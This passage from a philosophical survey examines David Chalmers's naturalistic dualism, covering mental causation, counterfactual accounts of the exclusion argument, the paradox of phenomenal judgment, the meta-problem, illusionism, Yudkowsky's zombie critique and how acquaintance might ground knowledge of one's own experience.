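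The objection that psychophysical laws lead nowhere is harder to answer. In 1996 Chalmers suggested picturing experience as "sitting down among the causal cracks" rather than floating above the brain. Russellian monism would give this picture a basis, because the laws of physics and the psychophysical laws would both follow from more basic laws about the inner nature of matter, and neither set would dangle from the other. Chalmers conceded in 2002 that without this addition, epiphenomenalism gives a fragmented picture of nature in which experience is only weakly integrated with everything else. He called the view inelegant but thought it had no fatal problem.

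Non-reductive physicalists also need basic principles that connect brain states with experiences. They call these principles necessary truths rather than laws of nature, but Chalmers thinks this makes little difference to the structure of the theory. If he is right, the complaint about danglers favours reductive physicalism over all the other views, but gives less reason to prefer non-reductive physicalism to dualism.

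### Regularity and overdetermination

Some dualists want to keep causal closure and still say that the cook's pain moves her hand. They can do this by adopting an undemanding account of causation. On a view associated with David Hume, one kind of event causes another if the second uniformly follows the first. People in pain regularly pull away from what hurts them, so on this view pain causes withdrawal, even though the physical causes would have been enough.

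A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, because low air pressure produces both. So defenders of the regularity account have to add a condition that excludes the barometer, and a dualist needs one that does not also exclude the pain. This is difficult because naturalistic dualists describe the pain in much the same way as the barometer reading. Burn produces the pain and also leads to the movement. Chalmers considered the regularity account in 1996 and rejected it. A version that counts any lawful connection as causal seemed implausible to him for the same kind of reason.

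A second way is to accept that the movement has two sufficient causes. Perhaps Burn and the pain each have a separate basic causal connection to the movement. Chalmers took this view seriously without adopting it.

Defenders of overdetermination can answer the charge that it requires an enormous coincidence. If two marksmen hit a man at the same instant, the timing needs an explanation, such as an order to fire. Similarly, the pain and Burn always occur together because a law of nature connects them. Another problem is that the view adds a causal connection from pain to movement on top of this psychophysical law, and the connection must always agree with what physics already implies. Without it, every hand would still move exactly as it does, so someone who wanted pain to matter to behaviour may find the view unsatisfying.

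Gregg Rosenberg proposes, more ambitiously, that causation itself consists wholly or partly in experience. Physics describes which events lead to which, and on his view experience makes it the case that they do. Chalmers finds this worth exploring but notes that it seems to lead to panpsychism, since causation is everywhere. It is also unclear why causation should need anything to underlie it.

### Had the pain been absent, would the hand have moved?

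Many philosophers understand causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. If the cook's hand would have stayed on the pan had she felt no pain, then the pain seems to have made it move. The question is whether a dualist who accepts closure can say this.

Vaassen, in *Dualism and Exclusion*, answers it with a method that David Lewis devised and that is standard in this debate. To find out what would have happened without the pain, we look at the possible worlds that lack the pain but are otherwise as close as possible to ours. Lewis ranks closeness by these considerations, with the most important first:

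1. Avoid large and widespread violations of our laws of nature.
2. Match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of our laws.

Two worlds are candidates. In one, the psychophysical law fails once, so Burn occurs without any pain. In the other, a physical law fails once, just before Burn would have occurred, so a few neurons do not fire and neither Burn nor pain occurs.

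| | Psychophysical law fails once | Physical law fails once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burn | Occurs | Does not occur |
| Pain | Absent | Absent |
| Hand | Moves | Stays on the pan |
| Later physical history | Same as ours | Different from ours |

Each world contains one small violation, so they do equally well on the first and third considerations, and the second decides between them. If the psychophysical law fails, every physical fact stays the same forever and only a moment of pain is missing. If the physical law fails, the cook has a worse burn, perhaps goes to hospital, and that world's history moves further from ours. The world in which the psychophysical law fails is therefore closer to ours. Her hand moves in that world, so on Lewis's ranking it would have moved without the pain.

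In the closest world without Burn, the physical law fails and the hand does not move, so the movement depends on Burn but not on the pain.

Chalmers reached the opposite answer by holding all the laws of nature fixed. But if no law fails and physics is deterministic, the pain can be absent only if the past was different too, perhaps because she never touched the pan. If we allowed such reasoning in general, we would have to say that if the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure would have been steady and there would have been no storm. The barometer would then count as a cause of the storm. Bennett thinks a dualist who changes Lewis's ranking in this way gives up too much to save mental causation, and the barometer example suggests she is right.

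Thomas Kroedel proposes a smaller change. He ranks any violation of a psychophysical law as a greater departure from our world than a violation of an ordinary law. The closest world without the pain is then the one in which the physical law fails, and in that world the hand does not move. The movement therefore depends on the pain, and Kroedel concludes that the pain is a cause. His ranking does not bring back the barometer problem, because psychophysical laws connect a brain state with an experience at the same time, so keeping them fixed never requires a different past. Zombies are still possible on his view, but only in worlds very unlike ours.

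Kroedel calls the position super-nomological dualism, since it makes psychophysical laws in a sense more necessary than other laws. *Mental Causation*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the position as "a peculiar version of naturalistic dualism". The obvious objection is that Kroedel gives these laws a special status only to get the answer he wants. He replies that dualists already think the mind is special, and that it may be easier to imagine electricity without magnetism than one's own body without one's mind. This reply is hard to reconcile with the zombie argument, in which we imagine a body without a mind. He also compares his assumption with dark matter, which astrophysicists posited to save their theory of gravity. But astronomers can look for the effects of dark matter, whereas no observation could reveal that psychophysical laws have a special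 status.

Kroedel's ranking does not eliminate double causing either. Suppose Burn had occurred without the pain. Every world where that happens violates the psychophysical law, but the closest one matches ours in all its physical facts, so Burn would still have been enough to move the hand. Kroedel can accept this and say that the double causing is harmless, because a law explains why both causes are always present.

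Kim objected more generally to views of this kind that genuine agency requires a connection between mental causes and movements, such as a transfer of energy, and that dependence is not enough. Kroedel answers with an example from Jonathan Schaffer. In a resting muscle, the protein myosin is under tension and would bind to nearby filaments of actin, but another protein, tropomyosin, covers the binding sites. A nerve signal releases calcium, the tropomyosin moves aside, and the muscle contracts. The calcium removes an obstacle but doesn't supply the energy for the movement, so if agency required an unbroken transfer of energy from the mental cause to the movement, nobody would ever act.

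The example seems to refute Kim's requirement, but it does not show that pain is much like calcium. Lewis's original ranking implies that the muscle would not contract without the calcium. We can conclude the same about the pain only if we accept Kroedel's ranking.

### Does the exclusion argument favour physicalists over dualists?

Lewis's method also helps explain why Bennett thinks non-reductive physicalists can escape the exclusion argument. She proposes that two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would have produced it without the other, as when two marksmen shoot a man and either bullet alone would have killed him.

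A physicalist can deny that Burn would have moved the cook's hand without the pain. If "Burn" refers to the whole relevant physical situation, Burn without pain is impossible. If it refers only to the firing of certain neurons, those neurons could fire without any pain, for instance in a laboratory dish, but then no hand would move. Dualists cannot give this reply, because on their view the closest world with Burn and no pain is one in which a psychophysical law fails and everything physical stays the same, including the movement. Bennett concludes that dualists must give up Efficacy, accept overdetermination of the firing-squad kind, or deny Closure. She does not claim to have refuted them, because they might plausibly deny Closure.

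List and Stoljar, in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, argue that dualists can make a reply much like the physicalist's. They point out that the exclusion argument relies on a principle: if Burn is a sufficient cause of the movement, nothing distinct from Burn is also a sufficient cause of it. Whether this is plausible depends on what "distinct" means. Two properties may be:

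- numerically distinct, if they are not the same property
- metaphysically distinct, if each could occur without the other in some possible world
- nomologically distinct, if each could occur without the other under our laws of nature.

The principle is too strong if it concerns numerical distinctness. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck at red cards and now sees a scarlet one. The card's being scarlet is enough to make her peck, but surely its being red is also a cause. The principle would wrongly exclude one of these causes, because redness and scarletness are numerically distinct. They are not metaphysically distinct, however, since nothing can be scarlet without being red.

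List and Stoljar think the principle is also too strong if it concerns metaphysical distinctness. They imagine a university where a committee of the most successful professors always decides who gets tenure. A junior lecturer loses his job because the university rejects his application, and also because the professors vote against him. These two causes are metaphysically distinct, because the university could have had other rules. That leaves a principle about nomological distinctness, which does not threaten naturalistic dualists, because they hold that under our laws Burn never occurs without pain, and so the two are not nomologically distinct.

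Vaassen agrees that the committee is a counterexample, but he denies that pain and Burn are related in the same way. Removing the university's decision requires changing the professors' vote or the rules that give the vote its effect. The most natural change is to the vote, and then the lecturer keeps his job. Removing the pain requires only suspending a psychophysical law for a moment, and the hand still moves. Vaassen therefore proposes a weaker exclusion principle. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing connected with that cause merely by an ordinary law of nature is also a cause of the effect. This principle allows both the vote and the university's decision to be causes but still excludes the pain. It does not rule out Kroedel's dualism, because his psychophysical laws are not ordinary ones.

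Vaassen's argument seems stronger here. Given the university's rules, the professors' vote partly makes up the university's decision, whereas on a dualist view Burn does not make up the pain. A dualist could reject Lewis's ranking, but would then need another on which barometers do not count as causes.

List and Stoljar also acknowledge that they answer only the claim that pain cannot be a cause if Burn is one. A more modest critic could say that, since Burn is enough to move the hand, we have no reason to think the pain moves it too. This objection looks harder for naturalistic dualists to answer, because on their view the physical evidence would be the same whether or not the pain was a cause.

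In *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, White (2018) offers dualists a closer connection between pain and the brain by arguing that psychophysical laws hold in every possible world, even though mental events are not physical. His argument assumes that properties have their causal dispositions essentially, so a property could not behave differently and still be the same property. Burn could not then occur without pain, and a dualist could answer the exclusion argument just as Bennett's physicalist does.

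This position lets pain be a cause, but it makes zombies impossible and so gives up Chalmers's main reason for thinking that pain is anything over and above the brain. Bennett doubts that such a position is coherent, or that it deserves to be called dualism. She adds that its supporters, like physicalists, would have to explain why zombies seem possible, and could no longer use the possibility of zombies to argue that experience is non-physical.

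## How people come to say that they are conscious

Talking and writing are behaviour, so on Chalmers's theory the cook's pain is no more needed to explain why she says "I'm in pain" than why she pulls her hand off the pan. A philosopher's consciousness is also not needed to explain why he or she writes a four-hundred-page book about it. These conclusions are harder to accept than the one about the cook's hand, which may be tolerable. Chalmers called this the greatest tension that a theory like his has to face.

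### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of judgment connected with experience. Someone looking at a red book might judge:

- "That's red", which is about the book
- "I'm having a red sensation", which is about her experience of it
- "Sensations are mysterious", which is about experience in general.

Her eyes and visual cortex detect and classify the light that the book reflects, and it would not be very surprising if that were enough to explain why she judges the book to be red. But one would expect her judgments about her sensations, and about consciousness itself, to depend on her being conscious.

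By a judgment Chalmers means a functional state, roughly whatever disposes a person to say a certain thing and to act accordingly. A zombie can therefore make the same judgments as its conscious twin. The paradox comes from four claims:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. Judgments about consciousness supervene logically on the physical.
3. Consciousness does not supervene logically on the physical.
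4. We know that we are conscious.

Claims 1 to 3 imply that a person's consciousness is irrelevant to explaining why she judges that she is conscious, just as the cook's pain is irrelevant to explaining why her hand moves. This does not strictly contradict claim 4, but it is hard to reconcile with it. We usually doubt that a belief is knowledge when we can explain it without supposing that it is true, as Chalmers thinks we arguably can with belief in UFOs. By contrast, astronomers believe in planets partly because there are planets.

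Chalmers illustrates the problem with his own zombie twin. The twin spends its days at a computer, writing chapters on the mysteries of consciousness. It professes a love of deep greens and purples, and it argues with zombie materialists, whose view is true in its world. It even laments the fate of its own zombie twin. As with the cook and her twin, the same physical explanation accounts for both Chalmers's book and his twin's.

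One could avoid the paradox by denying causal closure. Chalmers reports that the physicist Avshalom Elitzur did this in 1989. Elitzur argued that because people talk about consciousness, the laws of physics must be incomplete and consciousness must help direct physical processes. He suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be false. In 1993, the psychologist Roger Shepard wrote instead that we might have to accept the paradox.

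Elitzur's position is attractive because it lets the cook's pain cause her to say that she is in pain. But Chalmers thought in 1996 that it did little to make experience relevant to explaining what she says. An example in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) helps to show why. Suppose that consciousness collapses quantum wave functions in certain circumstances, with the standard probabilities. We could then explain what people say by supposing that something collapses wave functions in those circumstances, without adding that it is conscious.

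But he now grants that such an explanation would be incomplete, much as a computational account of behaviour is incomplete if it leaves out the neurons that do the computing. Interactionists therefore have an advantage on this point over anyone who thinks that experience has no effects, but this does not show that closure is false. Elitzur would still need a reason to think that physical processes alone could not produce talk about consciousness, and there are reasons to think they could.

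### Why an unconscious system might talk like this

Chalmers asks us to imagine an intelligent machine that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. It tells us there is a red tricycle over there, and we ask how it knows. It would be odd for the machine to reply that sensors 78 to 84 were active in a certain pattern, because it does not need such detailed access to its own parts. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1972) could reason about a virtual world and even justify some of its conclusions without knowing its own code.

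The machine would more likely say that it just sees the tricycle, and that the tricycle just looks red. If it reflected further, it might wonder why red looks one way and blue another. We would know that the two colours put it into different internal states, but it would have no access to what those states consist of. It might eventually say that it knows it is only electronic circuits, and ask how circuits could explain its experience.

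Chalmers offers this only as a sketch and leaves open whether the machine would be conscious. One can explain the machine's claims without answering that question. He concludes that consciousness is surprising even though claims about it are not.

A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) It imagines beings who have all our abilities but no experience, and does not assume that they claim to have any. Suppose we show one of them a rose and ask how it knows that the rose is red:

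- It will not describe the photoreceptors in its eyes, because it may know no biology.
- It will not say that its mouth simply moved, because it can tell deliberate speech from a spasm as well as we can.
- It will therefore say that it received some visual information. This cannot be just a verbal description, because the zombie can draw the rose, including the bend of the stem. It must be more like a two-dimensional picture.
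- The colours in the picture cannot reach it as numbers. If we showed a person a grid of numerical colour codes for a tenth of a second, she could not say what it depicted, yet she recognises a rose that quickly.

The zombie will therefore say that each point in the picture just strikes it as having a certain colour. The blogger asks how this differs from what people say about "the mysterious redness of red".

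Both arguments make it plausible that a system without experience would describe its perceptions as immediate and hard to analyse. They are less convincing about why the system would find those perceptions mysterious. It could treat red as a basic category, with nothing further to say about it, and never suspect that it had come across anything non-physical.

### The meta-problem

The meta-problem of consciousness is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Chalmers worked on it long before he named it in 2018. As a graduate student he wrote *Consciousness and Cognition*, which he never tried to publish but still counts among his favourite papers, according to his web page *papers on consciousness*. In it he proposed that a theory of mind should explain both why we are conscious and why we claim to be, and that the two explanations should fit together.

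Chalmers is concerned with what he calls problem intuitions more than with everyday reports such as "I'm in pain." These include the intuitions that consciousness is not physical, that explaining what the brain does would not explain it, and that a physical duplicate of a person might lack it. A solution to the meta-problem has to be topic-neutral, meaning that it explains these intuitions without mentioning consciousness. The meta-problem is officially one of the easy problems, because solving it only requires explaining why people are disposed to say and judge certain things.

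Nobody knows how common these intuitions are. Chalmers cites a 2018 study in which Gottlieb and Lombrozo found that people consider phenomena tied to subjective experience relatively hard for science to explain. But he found little other research on the central intuitions, and he notes that some people reject them all.

Many proposed solutions start from the fact that introspection does not reveal what is going on in the brain. David Armstrong compared this to a stage illusion in which a cloth covers a woman's head and she appears to be headless. The audience goes from not seeing a head to thinking they see that there is no head. Similarly, Armstrong thought, we go from not noticing that experience is a brain process to thinking we notice that it isn't one. Chalmers objects that we often cannot see someone's head, for example because another person is in the way, yet we do not think the head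 is missing.

Beliefs pose a more general difficulty. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France usually knows immediately that she believes it but has no idea what in her brain the belief consists of. Yet few people find such a belief mysterious in the way they find pain mysterious. A solution therefore has to identify what distinguishes experiences from beliefs.

Chalmers's favoured approach builds on a theory of colour. The visual system has little information about the physical properties of surfaces, but it needs to keep track of which surfaces are similar. It can do this efficiently by representing objects as having simple qualities such as redness, whether or not they have them. Derk Pereboom and others have suggested that introspection misrepresents our mental states in a similar way. In Chalmers's version, a person stands in a complicated physical relation to a red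 book, but her brain represents this as a simple relation of being aware of red. She also has a sense of being directly acquainted with the redness and with her awareness of it. Beliefs may lack this sense of acquaintance, which would explain why they puzzle us less.

Chalmers admits that in some respects this is closer to a detailed description of the intuitions than to an explanation of them. He also credits François Kammerer with raising another problem. People readily accept that objects may not really have the colours they appear to have, but find it much harder to accept that their pains are not real. If the brain represents both in the same way, it is unclear why people respond differently.

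One way to test such proposals is to write programs that implement them. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple one, based on a theorem prover, that uses some of the principles in Chalmers's earlier work and in Kammerer's. Its reports resemble human reports about experience in some respects, although it is so simple that most people would deny that it is conscious. This is some evidence that such reports don't require experience, but the program reproduces only a small part of what people say about experience.

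The meta-problem also provides a test for theories of consciousness. If a mechanism is the basis of consciousness, one would expect it to help explain why people say they are conscious. Integrated information theory, which identifies the basis of consciousness with a measure of how a system integrates information, seems to do badly on this test, because it implies that a simulation with no integrated information could make all the same reports. Global workspace theory does better, because a person can plausibly report only information that is widely available in her brain, but this doesn't yet explain why she finds consciousness puzzling. The test is especially useful to naturalistic dualists, who cannot choose between psychophysical laws by experiment alone.

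According to Closer To Truth's *meta problem of consciousness*, 39 colleagues responded to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. David Papineau, in his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), agrees that explaining the intuitions is the key to understanding consciousness, but objects that Chalmers still relies too heavily on the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts when he argues against physicalists. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that work on the meta-problem will make the hard problem easier.

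### The illusionist argument

Illusionists think that solving the meta-problem would leave no hard problem to solve. Strong illusionists hold that nobody has phenomenal experiences and that we only seem to have them. They can compare belief in consciousness with belief in gods. If psychological needs and social forces fully explain why people believe in gods, the fact that so many people do is no longer much evidence that gods exist. Chalmers wrote in 1996 that the parallel argument about consciousness was "surely the single most powerful argument" for reductive or eliminativist views. He set out a version of it in 2018:

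1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Someone who accepts this conclusion has little reason to keep believing in consciousness, though it doesn't strictly follow that nobody is conscious. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify that belief once we have explained away all our intuitions. He expects any answer to require heavy-duty metaphysics, such as substance dualism or a mysterious intrinsic subjectivity, and thinks illusionism is far less extravagant.

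Chalmers replies that much depends on what "independent" means. A neuroscientist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing only her brain. The explanation would not mention the table, but she would have no reason to doubt that the table is there, because it caused the brain activity. In the same way, an explanation of our beliefs could leave out consciousness even if consciousness was among their causes. Chalmers prefers a view of this kind, which he calls realizationism, on which consciousness carries out the processes that lead people to say they are conscious. It might do so on either interactionism or Russellian monism.

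Naturalistic dualists who think that experience merely accompanies these processes cannot give this reply. They have to say that experience is part of our beliefs about it, or that it justifies those beliefs without causing them.

Chalmers also rejects the comparison with gods because, as he argued about parsimony, people did not posit pain to explain something else. His argument against strong illusionism is that people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism were true, they never would. The illusionist can reply that her theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious.

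Neither side is likely to persuade the other at this point, and Chalmers concedes that the illusionist's side of the exchange is more interesting. But the debunking argument does show that if we could completely explain people's reports without appealing to experience, the reports alone would no longer be evidence of experience. The case for consciousness would then rest on what each person finds in her own case.

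Some philosophers argue that illusionism refutes itself, because when something seems a certain way to someone, that person is already having an experience. *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism* (2023) discusses this objection and the reply that the relevant kind of seeming is not experiential. Chalmers accepts such a reply. For example, people tend to think that they see their whole visual field in detail when they do not, and the illusion can consist simply in this false judgment. He therefore thinks that strong illusionism is coherent, though he thinks it is false.

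Chalmers thinks Dennett exploited the same ambiguity in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Dennett argued that a theory of experience has to explain why things seem to us as they do, and that his theory does this. Chalmers answers that it explains only why we are disposed to judge that things are a certain way.

Even if our beliefs about consciousness are justified, their truth may still look like a coincidence. If people's intuitions about consciousness can be explained without appealing to consciousness, and they are nevertheless correct, that seems to be luck. A naturalistic dualist can answer that psychophysical laws connect the relevant brain processes with experience, so the match is no accident. But on this view the laws could have been different, and Chalmers admits that it is hard to avoid a sense of coincidence entirely.

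### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky emphasized this coincidence in his scornful essay *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008). He thinks that zombies seem possible because people imagine consciousness as an inner listener, which hears their thoughts but does not produce them. A body could apparently function without such a listener. But if you attend to your own awareness, you may think "I am aware that I am aware", and you can say it out loud. Your awareness then seems to have affected your lips.

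Yudkowsky compares this to someone who receives a black box from aliens, prods it, and concludes that it has no effects because nothing happens. But the person can see the box, which is already an effect. If the box had no effects at all, the person would not know it was there.

He then divides Chalmers in two. The "outer Chalmers" is the physical system that writes the books, and it would write the same books if nobody were conscious. Yudkowsky concludes that it writes about consciousness for no good reason, and that what it writes happens to be true only by a kind of miracle. He counts three separate assumptions in the theory:

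- there are properties of consciousness that have no physical effects
- some unrelated physical process makes philosophers talk about consciousness
- the laws connecting the two are exactly right to make this talk true.

He finds Descartes's view simpler because, on that view, the soul makes people talk about the soul. He also finds reductionism, which he accepts, simpler.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, who is sympathetic to epiphenomenalism, replied that the match is no miracle if a law of nature guarantees it. The law could have been different, but so could the constants of physics. Yudkowsky answered in *Zombie Responses* that the law is the improbable extra assumption, because it doesn't follow from the other two assumptions.

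Chappell also argued that the outer Chalmers cannot be unreasonable, because without consciousness its words would have no more meaning than birdsong. Yudkowsky replied that one machine could draw a map of Texas, and another could go there and check whether the highways were in the right places. The map would be accurate or inaccurate even if neither machine was conscious. This seems right, and it makes what zombies say harder to dismiss as noise.

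Yudkowsky's list of assumptions is less fair, however. Every naturalistic dualist already needs psychophysical laws. If one of these laws connected experience with information available for report, the processes that lead people to report experiences would also give rise to those experiences, and the dualist would not need a further law to make the reports true. It would still be fortunate that the laws were of this kind, but that is one assumption rather than two.

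### Does the zombie argument lead to epiphenomenalism?

Yudkowsky presents epiphenomenalism as what people infer from the possibility of zombies. Chappell points out that Chalmers does not commit himself to epiphenomenalism. An interactionist can accept the whole zombie argument.

The disagreement depends partly on how one defines a zombie world. For Chalmers, it only has to match ours physically. *Zombie Responses* builds more into the definition, since its zombie world contains everything that causes, or results from, anything observable. Yudkowsky then argues roughly as follows:

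1. My inward awareness seems to cause me to say "I think therefore I am."
2. "Consciousness" refers to this inward awareness, or to whatever makes me say that I have it.
3. A zombie world contains every cause of my saying it.
4. So a zombie world probably contains consciousness, which contradicts its definition.

An interactionist can agree with all of this. If non-physical experience helps to cause speech, a world with every cause of speech must contain experience, but a world with only the physical facts need not. The two definitions coincide only if nothing non-physical has observable effects, which an interactionist denies. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does little to weaken the zombie argument against physicalism.

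The second premise, that "consciousness" means whatever makes people say they are conscious, is also doubtful. If that were what the word meant, it would be contradictory to suppose that something other than consciousness makes people say this. Chalmers thinks the supposition is coherent, whether or not it is true, so he rejects the definition.

The objection has force against naturalistic dualism, which adds causal closure to the zombie argument. Chalmers can fairly reject the label "epiphenomenalist", but the coincidence remains. It seems greatest if experience causes nothing, and smaller if experience is the inner nature of the physical causes.

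*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* challenges a different part of the case against dualism, the assumption that beings without qualia would be very unlikely to talk about them. If such beings would talk about qualia anyway, then people's talk about qualia is weak evidence that they have any. The blogger is unsure which side this helps. Epiphenomenalists no longer have to worry that physical processes could not produce such talk, but it remains a strange coincidence that we both talk about qualia and have them. The blogger therefore suggests that illusionists may benefit most, but adds that they still haven't explained why we so obviously have experiences. This uncertainty seems reasonable, because the argument undermines both an objection to dualism and a piece of evidence for consciousness.

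### Are the judgments themselves partly non-physical?

Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, argues that the paradox is merely apparent and arises only when people combine a dualist view of experience with a physicalist view of the rest of the mind. If experiences are non-physical, she says, dualists should hold that the people who have them, and their beliefs about them, are at least partly non-physical too.

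On this view, when the cook notices how her burn feels, the pain is part of her noticing. Yetter-Chappell compares this to humming a few bars of a song in the middle of a sentence to ask what it's called. A zombie has no pain for its judgment to contain, so it can't make the same judgment. Chalmers had suggested something similar about beliefs about experience. Yetter-Chappell goes further and says that zombies have no beliefs at all, only the brain activity that underlies beliefs in us.

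Robert Kirk objects to views of this sort. If the cook's brain processes also produced tiny electrical currents that mirrored those processes exactly but had no effects on them, she would never notice the currents and could not think about them. If her experiences have no effects either, it is hard to see how she could be any more able to think about the experiences. Yetter-Chappell replies that an experience by its nature has to be somebody's, so it is part of the subject in a way that the currents are not. This is a reasonable answer if subjects consist at least partly of experiences, but Kirk thinks that the brain does the noticing and remembering, so he has little reason to accept it.

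Yetter-Chappell also accepts the physicalist's explanation of what the cook's brain does. This leaves the problem Chalmers foresaw when he considered such a reply in 1996. Even if a zombie does not share our judgments, it makes the same sounds and types the same words, and we can still explain these without mentioning experience.

In one respect, Yetter-Chappell's view makes the problem larger. If conscious thoughts are non-physical and have no physical effects, they do not cause anything that people say, including "the tea is ready". She replies that people can still communicate, because the speaker's brain produces both the thought and the words, and the words then produce the right thought in the listener. That may be enough for communication, but all speech, not only talk about consciousness, now depends on psychophysical laws to match what people say with what they think.

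## How anyone could know about an experience that causes nothing

The cook who burns her hand believes she is in pain and would say she knows it. But if her pain has no effects, it did not help cause this belief, and critics argue that she therefore cannot know about the pain. In 1996 Chalmers granted for the sake of argument that experience has no effects, so that he could answer the strongest form of their objection.

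### Two arguments against self-knowledge

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker made two arguments of this kind in 1975. One relies on a causal theory of knowledge, on which a person can know about something only if it helped cause her belief. Suppose someone believes that John is in the pool, but neither John nor the pool helped cause her belief. Even if John is there, she does not know this. By the same standard, the cook does not know that she is in pain.

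Shoemaker's other argument concerns her zombie twin. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, discusses a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. If experience is not physical, the cook could have a zombie twin.
2. The twin would have the same beliefs about experience as she has, formed by the same mechanisms.
3. The twin's beliefs would be false and unjustified.
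4. If the same beliefs, formed by the same mechanisms, could be false and unjustified, then the cook's beliefs are unjustified too.
5. So if experience is not physical, the cook's beliefs about her own experience are unjustified.

Shoemaker concluded that zombies are impossible and that consciousness is a functional matter. A dualist cannot simply accept that our beliefs about experience are unjustified, because the case for dualism starts from the claim that we know we are conscious.

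### Why a reliable link is not enough

The simplest causal theory of knowledge faces problems unrelated to consciousness. Nagasawa (2009), in *The Knowledge Argument and Epiphenomenalism*, adapts an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman in which Tom tells Sally on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday. Sally can know that he will go, although his trip cannot have caused her belief because it has not happened yet.

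One could repair the theory by allowing the belief and the fact to have a common cause. Tom's intention causes both his trip and Sally's belief. But Burn, the state in which the cook's cortex registers the injury, also causes both her pain and her belief that she is in pain, so the repaired theory would allow her to know about her pain. Nagasawa argues more generally that any causal theory of knowledge is either false or no help to critics of epiphenomenalism.

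But the repair has a weakness. When Frank Jackson defended epiphenomenalism in 1982, he pointed out that a story in one newspaper can be good evidence that another newspaper carries a similar story, even though neither caused the other. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he later decided that this comparison did not help him. We know that the two stories have a common source only because of how newspapers in general have affected us. Similarly, the cook could use Burn as evidence of pain only if she already had another way of knowing that the two go together.

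A dualist could instead answer both of Shoemaker's arguments by appealing to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Psychophysical laws ensure that the cook is usually in pain when she judges that she is, whereas her twin's judgments about experience are usually false. Chalmers rejects this answer because he thinks a reliable link is too weak to account for how certain we are.

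If the cook's belief that she is in pain were justified only by a reliable link between the belief and the pain, she could not rule out that the link had failed this time and she felt no pain. We accept this kind of uncertainty about chairs. A brain in a vat, fed the right signals, could have exactly the experiences of someone looking at a chair. But the same doubt does not arise about the experiences themselves. The cook's pain is part of how things seem to her, so things could not seem just as they do now if she felt nothing. Philosophers who invent sceptical scenarios are careful to leave the subject's experiences unchanged, because if a scenario included flashing yellow and green lights and a deafening noise, you would know at once that you were not in it.

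This reasoning also counts against causal theories, since a causal link can fail. If it is right, even interactionists and physicalists, who can say that the cook's pain causes her belief, need something more to explain her certainty.

An opponent can deny that a person is certain she is conscious. Chalmers replies that anyone whose evidence leaves open the possibility that she is a zombie should conclude that she is one, since that would make the world simpler. This seems too quick, because a person could have overwhelming evidence that she is in pain without being absolutely certain of it, and would then have good reason to reject the simpler theory. A dualist who claimed only overwhelming evidence might be able to settle for reliabilism.

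### Acquaintance

Chalmers answers that the cook's pain itself justifies her belief that she is in pain. Having an experience is enough to put a person in a direct relation to it, which he calls acquaintance. On this view, nothing comes between the cook and her pain the way light and nerve signals come between her and the pan.

Acquaintance with an experience does not guarantee knowledge of it. People have many experiences they never form beliefs about, and a distracted person may misjudge what she is feeling. Chalmers claims only that an experience gives its subject evidence she would not have without it. He denies that he invented this idea to rescue his theory and cites Charles Siewert, who defends a similar view of self-knowledge but shows no sympathy for the claim that consciousness is explanatorily irrelevant.

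If there is such a relation, a causal theory of knowledge does not apply to our own experiences. The cook's belief would then be better justified than her twin's, even though the same mechanisms produced both, because she has evidence that her twin lacks. Critics object that she would have formed the belief even without the pain. Chalmers replies that a person can have evidence for a belief she would have held without it.

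That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection. A juror might hear conclusive evidence of a man's guilt but believe him guilty only because she dislikes his face. We would hesitate to call her belief knowledge, because it is not based on the evidence. Similarly, if the cook's pain made no difference to her belief, it is hard to see how the belief could be based on the pain.

Chalmers admits that acquaintance makes someone certain only in the right conditions, such as when she is paying attention. Tim Bayne raises a different objection based on this, arguing that the cook cannot be certain these conditions hold, so acquaintance cannot make her certain that she is in pain. Chalmers replies that this shows at most that she cannot be certain that her belief is certain. If she were not paying attention, her belief might be poorly justified, but she would still be in pain, whereas if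 a reliable link failed, there might be no pain at all.

### An experience as part of the belief about it

By 2003 Chalmers considered his earlier treatment of self-knowledge "at best suboptimal". He gave a central role to an idea he had only sketched in 1996, that an experience can be part of a belief about that experience.

Suppose the cook attends to her burn and thinks, "This feeling is like *that*." "This feeling" refers to whatever she is attending to, and "that" expresses a concept she has formed from the feeling itself. Chalmers calls it a direct phenomenal concept and pictures it as having a slot that the feeling fills. If a physically identical cook felt something different, that feeling would fill the slot instead, and her belief would be different.

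The cook's thought is informative, even though it may look as empty as "this is this", because it rules out every possibility in which she is feeling something else. Chalmers compares it with a case in which Jill shows Jack her favourite shape and he thinks, "This shape is a circle." Jack pointed to the shape and then described it, and he might have been looking at a square.

The proposal supports a stronger answer to each of Shoemaker's arguments. If the pain is part of the cook's belief, the two are more closely connected than a cause and its effect. Her zombie twin has no pain to fill the slot, so its concept is empty, and its belief is either false or has no content. The twin therefore does not share the cook's beliefs, and the second premise of the zombie argument is false. The proposal also helps with the problem about the juror, whose evidence, unlike the cook's pain, is not part of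 her belief.

Chalmers compares this kind of justification with ordinary inference, in which one belief supports another:

| | Belief inferred from another belief | Belief about a present experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Fits the content of the supporting belief | Matches the quality of the experience |
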